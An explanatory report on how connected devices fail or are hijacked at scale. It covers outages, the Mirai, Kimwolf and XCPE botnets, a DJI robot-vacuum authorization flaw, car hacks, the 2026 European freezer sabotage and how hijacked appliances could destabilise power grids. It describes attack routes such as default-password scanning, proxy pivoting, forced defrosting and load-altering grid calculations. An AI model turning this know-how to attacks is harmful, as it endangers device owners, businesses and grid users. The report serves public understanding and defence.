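The number of machines affected does not predict the harm very well. The 8.5 million computers that received CrowdStrike's update were less than 1% of all Windows machines, and Microsoft says the effects were broad because enterprises that run many critical services use CrowdStrike. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* cites a 2025 study that counted network disruptions at 759 hospitals. In Sheffield, a single faulty system affected the medical decisions of about 150 women.

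Repair time depended largely on where the repair had to be made. AWS could restore its service centrally, and household devices could then reconnect without a visit from a technician. CrowdStrike also corrected its file centrally, in 78 minutes, but many of its customers had to repair computers one at a time. The British card terminals needed no repair, since the fault disappeared when the year changed.

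How long people can wait also varies with the equipment. A household can manage without a speaker for 15 hours, but food in a freezer may spoil in that time, and a patient on a ventilator can wait only minutes. The attacks on French supermarket freezers could therefore threaten serious losses even though they affected far fewer machines than the CrowdStrike update.

Manual operation can reduce the harm if people are ready for it. British shops could take card payments on paper. During an outage, hospital clinicians have to record patient information on paper, which is slower and requires forms and staff who know how to use them. Mass General Brigham's executives drew lessons for future outages from the CrowdStrike failure, and hospitals can practise with planned downtime. But paper cannot replace a ventilator or a smoke detector.

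The fallback may also depend on the system that has failed, as it did for the companies that couldn't get their BitLocker keys. AWS customers similarly couldn't create or view support cases for almost three hours. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a faulty account system blocked legitimate users.

### When a maker closes its servers

A server closure can have the same effect as an outage, but permanently. In 2016 Nest closed the servers for the Revolv hub, a $300 device that let owners control lights, locks and other equipment from one app. Nest had bought the hub's maker less than two years earlier. The hubs stopped working, though the hardware had not failed.

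After other closures, devices have kept some of their functions. When the smart-home company Insteon shut down its servers without warning in April 2022, its app stopped working, but people could still use wall switches by hand. A group of customers later bought the business and restored the service. Belkin scheduled the cloud service behind most of its Wemo smart plugs and switches to end on 31 January 2026. Owners can still press the buttons, and some models also work through Apple's home system without Belkin's servers.

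Closures usually affect one maker's products, and customers often get notice, so they are less likely than a faulty update to cause sudden widespread harm. But they can leave many devices without security updates. If the maker also lets its domain name lapse, someone else can register it and receive connections from devices still trying to reach the old server. Devices that do not properly check the server's identity may then carry out the new owner's commands.

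## How have outsiders gained control of millions of consumer devices?

Outsiders have taken over consumer devices in three main ways. Some have broken into devices one after another, using flaws or passwords that many devices share. Others have sold products with malicious software already inside. Others have gone through the maker's server, which may pass a stranger's commands to every device connected to it if it doesn't check whether the sender is allowed to control them.

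The first two routes have produced the largest botnets. A botnet is a set of devices that one operator secretly controls. Operators often use botnets for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many devices send so much traffic to a website or network at once that it can no longer respond to real users.

### Mirai and factory passwords

Mirai appeared in August 2016 and spread mainly to home routers, cameras and security video recorders. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person starting each copy. An infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for other devices that allowed remote login. When it found one, it tried about sixty factory-set combinations of user name and password. If one worked, a server installed Mirai on the new device, which then began searching too. Researchers who later reconstructed the outbreak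 found that Mirai took over nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak in November.

The program stayed only in a device's working memory, so a restart removed it. But another infected device often found the device again within minutes, and on some models the owner could not change the password.

Mirai's operators could tell the devices whom to attack and for how long. On 21 October 2016, they or someone else using their code attacked Dyn, a company that ran domain name system servers for other firms. Twitter, Netflix and Reddit became hard to reach for hours in parts of the United States and Europe. Dyn estimated that at most 100,000 devices were used in the attack.

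One of Mirai's three authors had published the code a few weeks earlier, and other criminals began to adapt it. In November 2016 one of them tried to infect the home routers of Deutsche Telekom's customers. The attempt crashed the routers without giving the attacker control of them, and about 900,000 customers had trouble with their connections.

### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Mirai could only find devices that accepted connections from the open internet. A home router normally blocks such connections. Devices inside the home can contact servers outside, and the router lets the replies through, but it discards unrequested messages. A TV box with no password may therefore seem safe behind a router.

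Aisuru, a botnet active since at least August 2024, consisted largely of routers, cameras and video recorders. Cloudflare, which protects websites from DDoS attacks, estimated in 2025 that it had between one and four million devices. Its Android-based relative, Kimwolf, began to grow in August 2025 and got past home routers through residential proxy services. These services sell access to household internet connections, so that a customer's traffic appears to come from an ordinary home. The traffic passes through a program on a phone, TV box or other device in that home, sometimes without the owner's knowledge.

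A proxy service should let its customers reach only the internet beyond the home, but many also let them reach other devices on the home network. Kimwolf's operators could therefore send commands to a device in a home and, through it, search the network for other devices with the Android Debug Bridge switched on. This developer tool lets another computer install programs, and on many cheap TV boxes it needed no password. *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, by the proxy-tracking company Synthient, estimates that Kimwolf infected more than two million devices this way. About two-thirds were Android TV boxes with no security or authentication, according to the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, Krebs on Security (2026).

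Krebs on Security (2026) reported that, beyond homes, Kimwolf was surprisingly common in government and company networks, where it could also search for more devices to infect.

In November 2025 the two botnets sent a target 31.4 terabits of data per second, then the largest DDoS attack on record. It lasted 35 seconds, and Cloudflare's systems blocked it automatically (Paganini, 2026, *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare*). If two million devices had taken part equally, each would have sent about 16 megabits per second, which many household connections can manage.

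Synthient warned eleven proxy companies about the problem on 17 December 2025. SecurityWeek reported that one of them, IPIDEA, appears to have been Kimwolf's main route because it placed the fewest limits on what customers could reach, and that it released a fix later that month. Other companies followed, and Kimwolf broke into smaller pieces. By then rivals had copied the method. In early March 2026 a botnet called JackSkid averaged more than 150,000 active devices a day and another, Mossad, more than 100,000, according to Lumen, a network company whose figures were reported by The Hacker News.

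On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against all four botnets, which The Hacker News describes as variants of Mirai. The botnets had infected over three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. The operators rented access to the devices to other criminals, some of whom demanded money from their victims. Aisuru alone had issued more than 200,000 attack commands. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man whom U.S. prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf. Prosecutors said some victims lost more than a million dollars, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026).

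In the March operation, police seized internet domains and servers that the operators used to send commands, but they did not repair the devices, which remained open to anyone else who could reach them. Very large attacks became more common at first. Cloudflare counted 805 attacks above one terabit per second between April and June, more than six times as many as in the previous quarter, according to Expansión's *No es tu internet* (2026). Cloudflare (2026) reported that by the third quarter attackers had turned to shorter, more frequent attacks, with fewer very large ones. It is hard to tell how much of either change came from the operation.

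### XCPE and malware installed by the manufacturer

The TV boxes in the XCPE botnet came with malicious software already installed. On 2 November 2026 Google announced that it and several partners had cut off the servers behind XCPE, which consisted of more than 1.3 million Android devices. In an account quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet*, Google concluded "with high confidence" that the manufacturer, Videostrong Technology of Shenzhen, was responsible. Google had found the same backdoor, a hidden means of access, in many models and brands over several years, and did not think a mistake or one dishonest employee could explain this.

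The backdoor was part of the firmware and ran with the privileges of a system app. After starting up, it contacted a control server and received commands through MQTT, a messaging system that legitimate connected devices also use. If an owner deleted the malicious app, the box reinstalled it from a protected part of its storage at the next restart.

The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026) reports that operators could install programs on a box unnoticed, run commands, capture the screen and map the other devices on the home network. Google saw Videostrong's operators take live screenshots, send keystrokes and copy account details. According to Google, Videostrong also sold access to other criminals, who used the boxes mainly as residential proxies and to fake views of online ads.

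The usual advice to buy certified products would not have protected Videostrong's customers. In July 2025 Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices that also came with malware. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) describes those devices as uncertified. Cybernews' *Certified Android TV maker Videostrong backdoored its own devices*, however, notes that Videostrong's boxes had passed Google's tests. The malware loaded only after the owner first switched the box on, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). Google says it has since closed this gap.

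Google also expects the operation to cut criminals off from at least ten million other devices. These do not count toward the size of XCPE, because Videostrong's customers had infected them by other means. The customers lost contact with these devices because Google also took down the servers that controlled them.

The XCPE boxes still have the backdoor, and owners cannot remove it, so Synthient advises throwing the boxes away. A few of the infected products were karaoke machines, advertising screens and telehealth devices. An infected telehealth device is more serious than an infected TV box, because someone with this much access could presumably stop readings from reaching a patient's doctor.

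### How many devices are in a botnet?

Nobody can count a botnet's devices directly, except perhaps its operator. Researchers often count the internet addresses that contact a control server or send attack traffic. This method misses devices when several in the same home share an address, and it counts a device more than once when an internet provider gives it a new address every few days. Trend Micro's business unit TrendAI counted 1,472,554 XCPE devices over four months, so its total may also include some that were switched off or thrown away before the count ended.

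The largest recent estimate comes from Qrator Labs, another company that defends customers against DDoS attacks. It says the biggest botnet it tracks grew from 1.33 million devices to 13.5 million in about a year, according to TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks*. The attack traffic gives some reason to be cautious about this one company's estimate. One of the largest attacks that Qrator linked to the botnet in early 2026 peaked at just over 2 terabits per second. If all 13.5 million devices took part, each sent about 0.15 megabits per second, roughly a hundredth of the figure for Kimwolf. The operator may have used only a small part of the botnet, or the 13.5 million may include many addresses that no longer belonged to an infected device.

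Each company also mainly sees the attacks on its own customers. Qrator recorded four attacks above one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026. Cloudflare's figures imply that it saw as many as 130 in the same three months.

### Why botnets use the connection

Botnet operators usually don't care what a device was built to do. Mirai used cameras and video recorders to send traffic, and it would have worked much the same with other connected devices. Kimwolf and XCPE used TV boxes to send or relay traffic and to fake advertisement views. In October 2025 Aisuru's operators rebuilt their botnet to rent hundreds of thousands of devices to proxy services, which Krebs on Security described as a quieter and more lucrative business than DDoS attacks. Some of the demand for proxies came from people collecting data for AI projects.

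Outsiders have practical reasons to use the devices they control for sending data rather than for their physical functions. Nearly every connected device can send data in the same way, so one program can use many different products once it is running on them. Physical functions differ from model to model, and an operator would have to learn the commands for each. An owner whose lights flash or whose heating fails is also likely to unplug something, while a slightly slower connection may go unnoticed for years. Buyers will pay for household internet addresses, but it is less clear who would pay for control of physical functions, such as switching on strangers' televisions.

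These reasons concern profit, so they are of little use in predicting what an intruder who wants to cause harm would do. Such an intruder could use the same access differently, but would find mostly routers, cameras and TV boxes, which can do little physical damage. Sabotaging machinery requires access to other kinds of devices, and attacking a power grid would require devices that draw or supply a lot of electricity.

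Someone who wants many devices may not need to break into any of them, since proxy services and botnet operators rent them out. Google estimates that one such service, NetNut, had at least two million devices in its network. Google has also observed that when a proxy operator loses devices, it buys capacity from competitors, so customers may hardly notice a takedown. Proxy customers can normally only pass traffic through the devices, but Kimwolf spread because many services failed to enforce that limit.

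### The DJI Romo vacuum cleaners

The third route can give an outsider immediate control of a device's physical functions, because the maker's server is already set up to send the commands. In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, who owned a DJI Romo robot vacuum cleaner, wanted to steer it with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to work out how DJI's phone app communicated with the company's servers and to write his own app. When he connected his app to the servers, about 7,000 vacuum cleaners in 24 countries responded.

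Azdoufal gained access to the other robots without breaking into them. His app logged in with the access token for his own robot, a piece of data that shows the server who is connecting. The robots used MQTT, in which a central program called a broker sorts messages into channels and passes them to whoever has subscribed. DJI's broker checked that the token was genuine but not whether the channels Azdoufal asked for belonged to his robot, so he could subscribe to everyone else's.

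Security engineers call the first check authentication and the second authorization. DJI encrypted the connection between each robot and its servers, which stops outsiders from reading messages on their way to the server. This made no difference here because Azdoufal was receiving the messages from the server itself.

He could have steered the robot vacuum cleaners, watched and listened through their cameras and microphones, and looked at their floor plans of people's homes. The main danger was to privacy, because a vacuum cleaner can't do much physical damage. Strangers had already taken over another brand's robots in 2024, when they shouted insults through the speakers of several Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in the United States and used them to chase a dog.

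According to some reports, Azdoufal had access to more than 10,000 devices. That number includes DJI's portable power stations, which are large batteries that sent data to the same servers. About 7,000 of the devices were robots that he could have driven.

DJI said it had found the fault itself in late January, and it corrected its servers on 8 and 10 February. As in the AWS outage, the repair was central, so owners did not have to do anything.

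The AI tool saved Azdoufal much of the work of studying the app, and may have made the project possible for someone who would otherwise have given up. It did not have to defeat any protection on the other robots, so a programmer working without AI would have received the same messages.

### Remote access to cars

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network while a journalist was driving it on a motorway in St. Louis. They operated the air conditioning, radio and windscreen wipers, and then made the accelerator stop working. In a car park they disabled the brakes at low speed. They could also turn the steering wheel, but only when the car was in reverse.

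The researchers got into the vehicles through the entertainment system, which accepted connections from other devices on the same mobile network. That system could not send commands to the brakes or engine, but it was connected to a chip that could. They replaced the chip's firmware with a version that passed on their commands. This work took many months, and the commands differ between vehicle models. They estimated that as many as 471,000 vehicles had the vulnerable system. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and the mobile operator blocked the connections the researchers had used.

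More recent flaws have been in websites. In 2024 Sam Curry and three other researchers found that they could register as a dealer on one of Kia's systems and make themselves an authorized user of a customer's car. This took about 30 seconds, required only the number plate, and worked on most Kias made after 2013. Later that year Curry and a colleague got into an employee website at Subaru by resetting a worker's password, which gave them access to customers' connected cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. In 2025 the researcher Eaton Zveare described how he had made himself an administrator on the dealer website of a carmaker he did not name, which gave him access to more than 1,000 dealerships.

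Through these websites the researchers could typically find a car, unlock it and, in Kia's and Subaru's case, start its engine. Subaru's system also showed where a car had been over the past year. Owners can do most of these things with the maker's phone app, and they do not include braking or steering. The Jeep researchers had far more dangerous control but over fewer cars, since they had to work on a particular model and reach each vehicle separately. An intruder who could enter a carmaker's server and use it to install new firmware might gain dangerous control over many cars, but none of these researchers demonstrated that.

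All of them reported the flaws, which the carmakers then fixed. Earlier, in 2010, a former employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's password to enter a system for disabling the cars of customers who had fallen behind on their payments. More than 100 cars would not start or sounded their horns until their owners disconnected the batteries. He did not need to exploit a software flaw, because the system's ordinary commands could immobilize cars.

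## When has remote control of many machines caused physical damage?

The clearest case began in France on the night of 11 October 2026. Intruders took control of refrigeration systems at about 700 supermarkets, butchers and other food businesses and used them to warm the food inside. Most earlier attacks on industrial equipment reached fewer sites or did less physical damage. The French attack gives some reason to doubt a common explanation for this among industrial security specialists, which is that attackers can get into a system but don't understand the machinery well enough to break it.

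### Forced defrosting in French shops

Charles Dezon, who manages an Intermarché supermarket in Gradignan, in south-western France, thinks the attack on his store began at about 11 p.m. Nobody noticed until 4 a.m., when a delivery driver found the stockroom flooded. The cold room had reached 50 °C and set off the sprinklers, according to IT Pro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*.

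At a supermarket near Bordeaux, the intruders changed freezer settings from −22 to 150 °C, and a technician saw several settings change every second. Infosecurity Magazine took this as a sign of automation, since a person could not type that fast. UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran* reports that, according to French intelligence services, the group they blame had also used a scanning tool to look for refrigeration systems on the public internet. A small team could plausibly have attacked hundreds of shops in one night by using a scanner to find the controllers and a script to change their settings.

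The high temperature settings probably did less damage than the defrosting, because a thermostat can only keep the compressor off, while a defrost cycle adds heat. *Une cyberattaque contre les systèmes frigorifiques paralyse des centaines de supermarchés français* (Techniques de l'Ingénieur, 2026) reports early findings suggesting that the intruders forced the equipment to defrost. IT Pro cites reports that they kept it defrosting continuously. Heaters running for hours in an insulated room could explain the 50 °C in Gradignan and the fires.

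French authorities say the attack caused at least 15 fires, according to *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026). Eastern Eye's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack that overheated fridges and destroyed food* reports that Les Mousquetaires, the group that runs Intermarché, initially said some stores had smoke from overheating equipment but that it knew of no fires at its own outlets. The fires must have happened at other companies' sites or come to light later.

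Eastern Eye's *European supermarkets hit by second wave of freezer cyberattacks after France incident* reports that in some cases the intruders also disabled the alarms, which may help explain why staff took hours to notice. Intermarché's chief executive, Thierry Cotillard, put the losses at tens of millions of euros nationwide. Helsinki Times' *Cyberattacks hit supermarket refrigeration systems across Europe* (2026) reports that some stores lost more than €100,000 of stock. Cotillard's estimate is plausible, since an average loss of €50,000 at 700 sites would come to €35 million.

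### Counting the French sites

Published counts of the French sites range from about 250 to 700, mainly because they appeared at different times and included different businesses. An early count from the news agency AFP included 150 to 200 Intermarché stores and nearly 100 Coopérative U stores. The chains then confirmed higher numbers to AFP. Tahiti Infos' *Des supermarchés français touchés par une cyberattaque inédite de leurs installations frigorifiques* (2026) lists at least 300 stores from Intermarché and Netto, fewer than 100 from Coopérative U, 80 from Carrefour, about 30 from Monoprix and several from E.Leclerc.

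These add up to roughly 500, which matches the initial estimate in Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*. Romania's cybersecurity agency gave a figure of at least 350, according to Gândul's *Incident de securitate ce vizează vulnerabilități ale unor instalații frigorifice*.

The economy minister gave a count of 700 on 13 October. The official French report of 9 November also gives about 700, and the victims it covers include small butchers, a slaughterhouse and food-processing plants, which the supermarket chains would not have counted. About 700 is therefore the best figure for sites. The number of refrigerators is harder to estimate, because one supervisor can control dozens of cabinets and the intruders may not have changed all of them.

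### The controllers and the way in

On 12 October, France's computer emergency response team, CERT-FR, published an alert, *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026). Its first version named only two Danfoss product families. The national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, which includes CERT-FR, soon added two more, Copeland XWEB and Dixell XWEB, in a statement carried in Global Security Mag's *incident de sécurité ciblant les contrôleurs à distance des installations de réfrigération* (2026). Dixell is an Italian brand owned by Copeland.

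The attacks continued after the first night. An E.Leclerc store in Lescure-d'Albigeois with Dixell equipment lost its refrigerated stock on the night of 12 October, according to *Cyberattaque des frigos de supermarchés* in Tom's Guide. CERT-FR warned that attacks were probably continuing.

Danfoss said that most of the affected units were old products that no longer received updates. It had ended support for the AK-SC 355 in 2016 and for the AK-SM 800 in 2021, according to UA.News' *Хакеры атаковали холодильные системы в восьми странах Европы*, which summarizes a Fortune article. The intruders also reached some newer AK-SM 800A supervisors, which Danfoss still supported but whose owners had not installed the updates. Fixes for known flaws in the AK-SM 800A had been available since August 2025.

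No public evidence establishes that the intruders used these flaws. Amir Preminger, Claroty's chief technology officer, declined to link the flaws to the intrusion even though his company had found several of them. In some later attacks the intruders may not have needed a flaw. Danfoss said that the systems at 17 Dutch businesses had default passwords and were outside secure networks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cyberattacks hit supermarket refrigeration across eight EU nations*. In Portugal, the owner of seven affected Intermarché stores said the attack seemed to target an outside company that managed their refrigeration.

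Kevin Tellier of Synacktiv, which had reported similar flaws to Danfoss three years earlier, said a 15-year-old could have carried out the French attack. Preminger also thought it unsophisticated, but he pointed out that mistyping a number doesn't start a defrost, so someone had to know that defrosting would do the damage.

### The spread across Europe

A second wave of attacks began overnight on 1 November. Among early reports, The Tribune's *7 EU countries report cyberattacks targeting supermarket refrigeration systems* listed seven countries, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (2026) listed nine. By 13 November, DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) listed eleven: Belgium, Luxembourg, Sweden, the Netherlands, Ireland, Estonia, Portugal, Italy, Finland, Germany and Romania. It also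 noted attempted attacks on British meat plants.

The second wave reached more countries but far fewer sites. News reports list about 80 in Belgium, 17 in the Netherlands, 13 in Ireland, seven in Portugal, six Coop stores in Sweden, four in Luxembourg and one in Estonia. The total is nearly 130, less than a fifth of the French figure. It excludes an unknown number of stores, including those of the Swedish chain Ica, but includes about 20 Belgian stores whose owners had not confirmed an attack.

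The attacks hit only a small part of each chain. In Ireland, they hit 13 of SuperValu's 223 stores. Carrefour lost refrigeration at 15 of its 700 Belgian stores, and Coop at six of about 800 in Sweden, according to Khaleej Times' *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe forcing food disposal* (2026). Ica said its affected stores had connections outside the chain's central network, and the Finnish retailer Kesko said much the same about its own, according to Help Net Security's *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (2026).

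Installers had also had three weeks to prepare since the French attack. Sabcobel, a Belgian refrigeration company, had secured about 90% of its installations, and some of the remaining 10% were in the shops that the intruders reached. Its chief executive said a full repair needed physical changes to the equipment as well as new software.

At one Ica store in Stockholm, staff noticed the attack at 5:30 a.m., three and a half hours after it began. By then all the freezers had reached 50 °C. The food was already lost, but Coop had its freezers working normally again the same day, and SuperValu's owner later said that all its stores were back to normal.

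Intruders also changed temperatures at three sites of France's national blood service after getting in through a supplier's remote-monitoring software. Alarms went off, and staff were there to move the blood products before any spoiled, according to The Indian Express' *How hackers took control of supermarket fridges across Europe*.

A larger attack might have been possible in Britain, where many shops use controllers from another maker, Resource Data Management (RDM). In late October a researcher found a serious flaw in them. Government agencies, retailers and security firms then took thousands of controllers off the open internet. Those controllers run tens of thousands of refrigerators and freezers, according to Cybernews' *Covert operation saves tens of thousands of UK fridges from rogue hackers*. RDM disputes the comparison with the French attack, saying that an intruder would first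 have had to obtain a piece of hardware. If RDM is right, the flaw was harder to discover, but buying one device might still have been enough to learn how to reach the rest.

### Who was responsible?

On 9 November France accused Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, of carrying out the October attacks. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives ciblant la France menées par des acteurs iraniens* (2026) describes the attacks as unprecedented in scale and aggressiveness. The French agencies' evidence includes servers used in the attack, similarities to other intrusions and traces of Farsi. CyberbanNews, a news outlet that the agencies tie to the unit, publicized the attack on 13 October, according to Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* (2026).

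The shared servers are better evidence than the language, which another group could have planted. Microsoft had also privately linked Iran to the sabotage at least two weeks before the French announcement, according to three people cited in The Korea Times' *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (2026). Iran denies involvement, and a pro-Russian group, NoName057(16), has made a rival claim.

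Nobody has established who carried out the second wave. Sabcobel's chief executive said the mechanism was exactly the same as in France, but by then the press had been describing forced defrosting for three weeks, so a different group could have copied it. The European Commission held coordination meetings with ENISA, the police agency Europol and national authorities, according to Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe’s Supermarkets*.

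### The Viasat modems in 2022

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, intruders disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and other European countries. The modems connected customers to KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Viasat said the intruders got in through a misconfigured remote-access system and moved to the part of the network that managed the modems. From there they sent management commands to many modems at once, overwriting data in the modems' memory so that they could no longer join the network.

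Viasat's own management system could already reach every device, so the intruders did not have to find each one on the internet. The attack did little direct physical damage. It cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon, but the turbines kept generating electricity.

Recovery took much longer than in the supermarkets. Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems by the end of March, and Enercon was still reconnecting turbines in April. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia for the attack.

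### Water and power controllers

Attackers have also targeted the controllers of water and power plants. ANSSI has received many reports of hackers targeting water management and renewable energy in France. Some control screens can be reached over the internet with a default password or none. Many industrial protocols, the rules by which machines exchange commands, don't check who sent a command. In Global Security Mag's *Recommandations à destination des acteurs du secteur de l'énergie et de l'eau*, ANSSI describes an attack that stopped a wind farm for a few hours. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports that intruders in Poland damaged remote terminal units, which link distant equipment to a control room, in December 2025.

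ANSSI also found that the Iranian hackers had targeted several small French hydroelectric plants at the same time as the refrigerators. It described the disruption at the plants as moderate. The Korea Times lists the July 2026 attacks on US water treatment plants as part of the Iran war.

US agencies say Shahid Kaveh is the same group as CyberAv3ngers, which broke into controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics in 2023. The agencies counted at least 75 compromised devices, 34 of them at American water and wastewater facilities. The intruders put political messages on the screens but did not seriously disrupt the American water supply. In County Mayo, Ireland, an attack on the same make of controller left more than 150 households without water for two days.

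Intruders can control a machine remotely without causing damage. In April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, for about four hours and released roughly 500 extra litres of water a second. The riverbed could carry many times that amount, so nothing flooded.

| Attack | What the intruders reached | Physical effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viasat, 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems | No damage to other machinery | Weeks |
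| County Mayo, 2023 | One local water scheme | More than 150 households without water | Two days |
| Norwegian dam, 2025 | One valve | Extra water, no damage | About four hours |
| French wind farm | One site | Turbines stopped | A few hours |
| French refrigeration, October 2026 | About 700 sites | Spoiled food and at least 15 fires | Technicians restored systems site by site |
| European refrigeration, November 2026 | More than 100 sites | Spoiled food | Same day at Coop in Sweden |

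Waterfall, an industrial security company, counted 57 attacks with physical effects in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. The count relies on public reports, so the fall could partly reflect companies disclosing less. It also includes many ransomware attacks in which criminals locked office computers but did not control any machinery, and the company stopped production as a precaution. An intrusion at 700 shops counts as one attack, the same as an intrusion at one factory.

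Such a count may miss some sabotage. In late August 2026, refrigeration failed at at least six shops on US military bases, and food spoiled. The military is investigating, but the Pentagon has not said whether a cyberattack was the cause, according to MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026).

### Do attackers need to understand the machinery?

In *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (2015), Michael Assante and Robert M. Lee argue that attackers need to understand the industrial process they target. They divide an attack into two stages. In the first, the attacker enters the network and collects information. In the second, the attacker uses that information to develop and test a way to produce the intended effect on a particular process. An attacker who stops after the first stage may be able to steal data or switch things off, but cannot count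 on causing a specific kind of damage.

Stuxnet is the best example of that second stage. This worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Centrifuges separate uranium by spinning very fast, and special drives set their speed. Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers worldwide, but it tampered only with Siemens industrial controllers connected to particular makes of drive running at the speeds enrichment requires. It made the centrifuges spin too fast and later far too slowly, and hid its altered code from engineers who inspected the controllers. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around that time. The worm's designers must have known the plant in great detail, and they probably tested it on similar centrifuges.

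ZionSiphon, malware that the security firm Darktrace described in April 2026, looks like an attempt by less capable programmers. It contained instructions to raise chlorine levels and water pressure at Israeli water plants. However, a coding error made its check for an Israeli location always fail, so it deleted itself instead of attacking. Much of its code for communicating with industrial equipment was also unfinished. This is better evidence than the coding error that the programmers were not ready to control a plant, because the error had nothing to do with water treatment.

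The Unitronics attacks also support the argument. The intruders had access to controllers that run pumps, and in the United States they mostly used it to display slogans. But they may have wanted only publicity, so their restraint does not show that they were unable to do more.

The French attack is the strongest evidence against the argument. The intruders seem to have needed only one fact about refrigeration, that a defrost heats the evaporator, which anyone can learn from a manual. They didn't have to write new firmware or work out how to overcome the compressor's protections, because the controllers already had a command that would ruin the food.

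How much an intruder needs to know depends on the machine and on the damage intended. Refrigeration is an unusually easy target because food spoils whenever cooling stops for long enough, and every freezer with a defrost heater contains a source of heat. A water plant may have storage tanks, staff who test the water, and pumps too small to deliver a dangerous dose. An intruder who wanted to poison people through such a plant would have to know about all of these, but interrupting the supply might only require stopping a pump.

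French authorities blame the same hackers for the attacks on the freezers and the hydroelectric plants, so the two can be roughly compared. The hackers spoiled food at hundreds of sites but caused only moderate disruption at the plants. They may have understood freezers better than turbines, or the plants may have been better protected or mattered less to them.

The intruders in the Viasat attack had to understand the modems and the system that managed them, but not what customers used the connections for. They could disable a household's internet access and a wind turbine's monitoring with the same command.

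How many machines an attacker can damage with one discovery depends on how similar the machines are. Every supermarket freezer has to defrost, and makers sell the same controllers to thousands of shops. Once someone has found the harmful command for a model, a script can send it to every unit it can reach with almost no extra work. But engineers program industrial controllers separately for each plant, so someone who wanted to damage 700 factories in specific ways might have to study most of them individually, even if all 700 used the same Siemens hardware.

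## Could hijacked appliances or solar inverters black out a power grid?

Someone who controlled enough electric heaters could disturb a power grid without getting into a power station. A grid stores very little electricity, so generators have to produce almost exactly as much as customers use, second by second. Operators can forecast demand because millions of households don't normally act together. An intruder who switched many appliances on or off at once would make those forecasts wrong.

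Grid frequency shows whether supply and demand match. Many power stations use heavy rotating machines that turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current. This is 50 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the machines give up some of their energy of motion and slow down, so the frequency falls. It rises when there is too much supply.

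In the first moments after a sudden change, the frequency falls each second by

f₀ × ΔP ÷ 2E

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power and E is the energy stored in the rotating machines. Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025), in *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, report that Britain's grid operator aims to keep E above 96 gigajoules. If demand rose by 1,000 megawatts (MW), the frequency would fall by 50 × 1,000 ÷ (2 × 96,000), or about 0.26 Hz, each second. Without any response it would reach 48.8 Hz, the level at which Britain starts to disconnect customers, in less than five seconds. In 2022 the operator's minimum was 140 gigajoules, which gives a slower fall of 0.18 Hz per second. Solar panels have no rotating parts, so this stored energy tends to shrink as they replace conventional power stations.

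Power stations and batteries with spare capacity respond within seconds, and over the next few minutes the operator brings in other generators to restore the normal frequency. Operators plan these reserves so that the grid keeps working after the sudden loss of any one generator, line or transformer, a rule engineers call N−1. If the reserves fall short, relays automatically disconnect groups of customers, a step called load shedding. If the frequency keeps falling, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse and can black out the whole grid.

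Load shedding worked in Britain on 9 August 2019. After a lightning strike, the grid lost about 1,900 MW of generation in quick succession and the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz. Relays cut off about a million customers, who had power again within an hour.

### The BlackIoT simulations

*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated an intruder who already controlled many air conditioners and water heaters in one region. To study the effect on grid frequency, it used a small standard model of the western US grid, with 315 megawatts of demand and nine buses (points where lines, generators or customers connect). When demand suddenly rose by about 30%, all the generators disconnected and the model grid shut down in less than ten seconds. An intruder would need about 90,000 1-kilowatt air conditioners, or 18,000 5-kilowatt water heaters, to produce that rise.

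A much smaller change caused a blackout in a model of Poland's grid at its summer peak in 2008. Demand rose by 1%, or 210 MW, and the power stations covered the increase. But an operator cannot choose which lines the extra power flows along, and one line after another overloaded and disconnected. In total, 263 lines failed and 86% of demand lost its supply.

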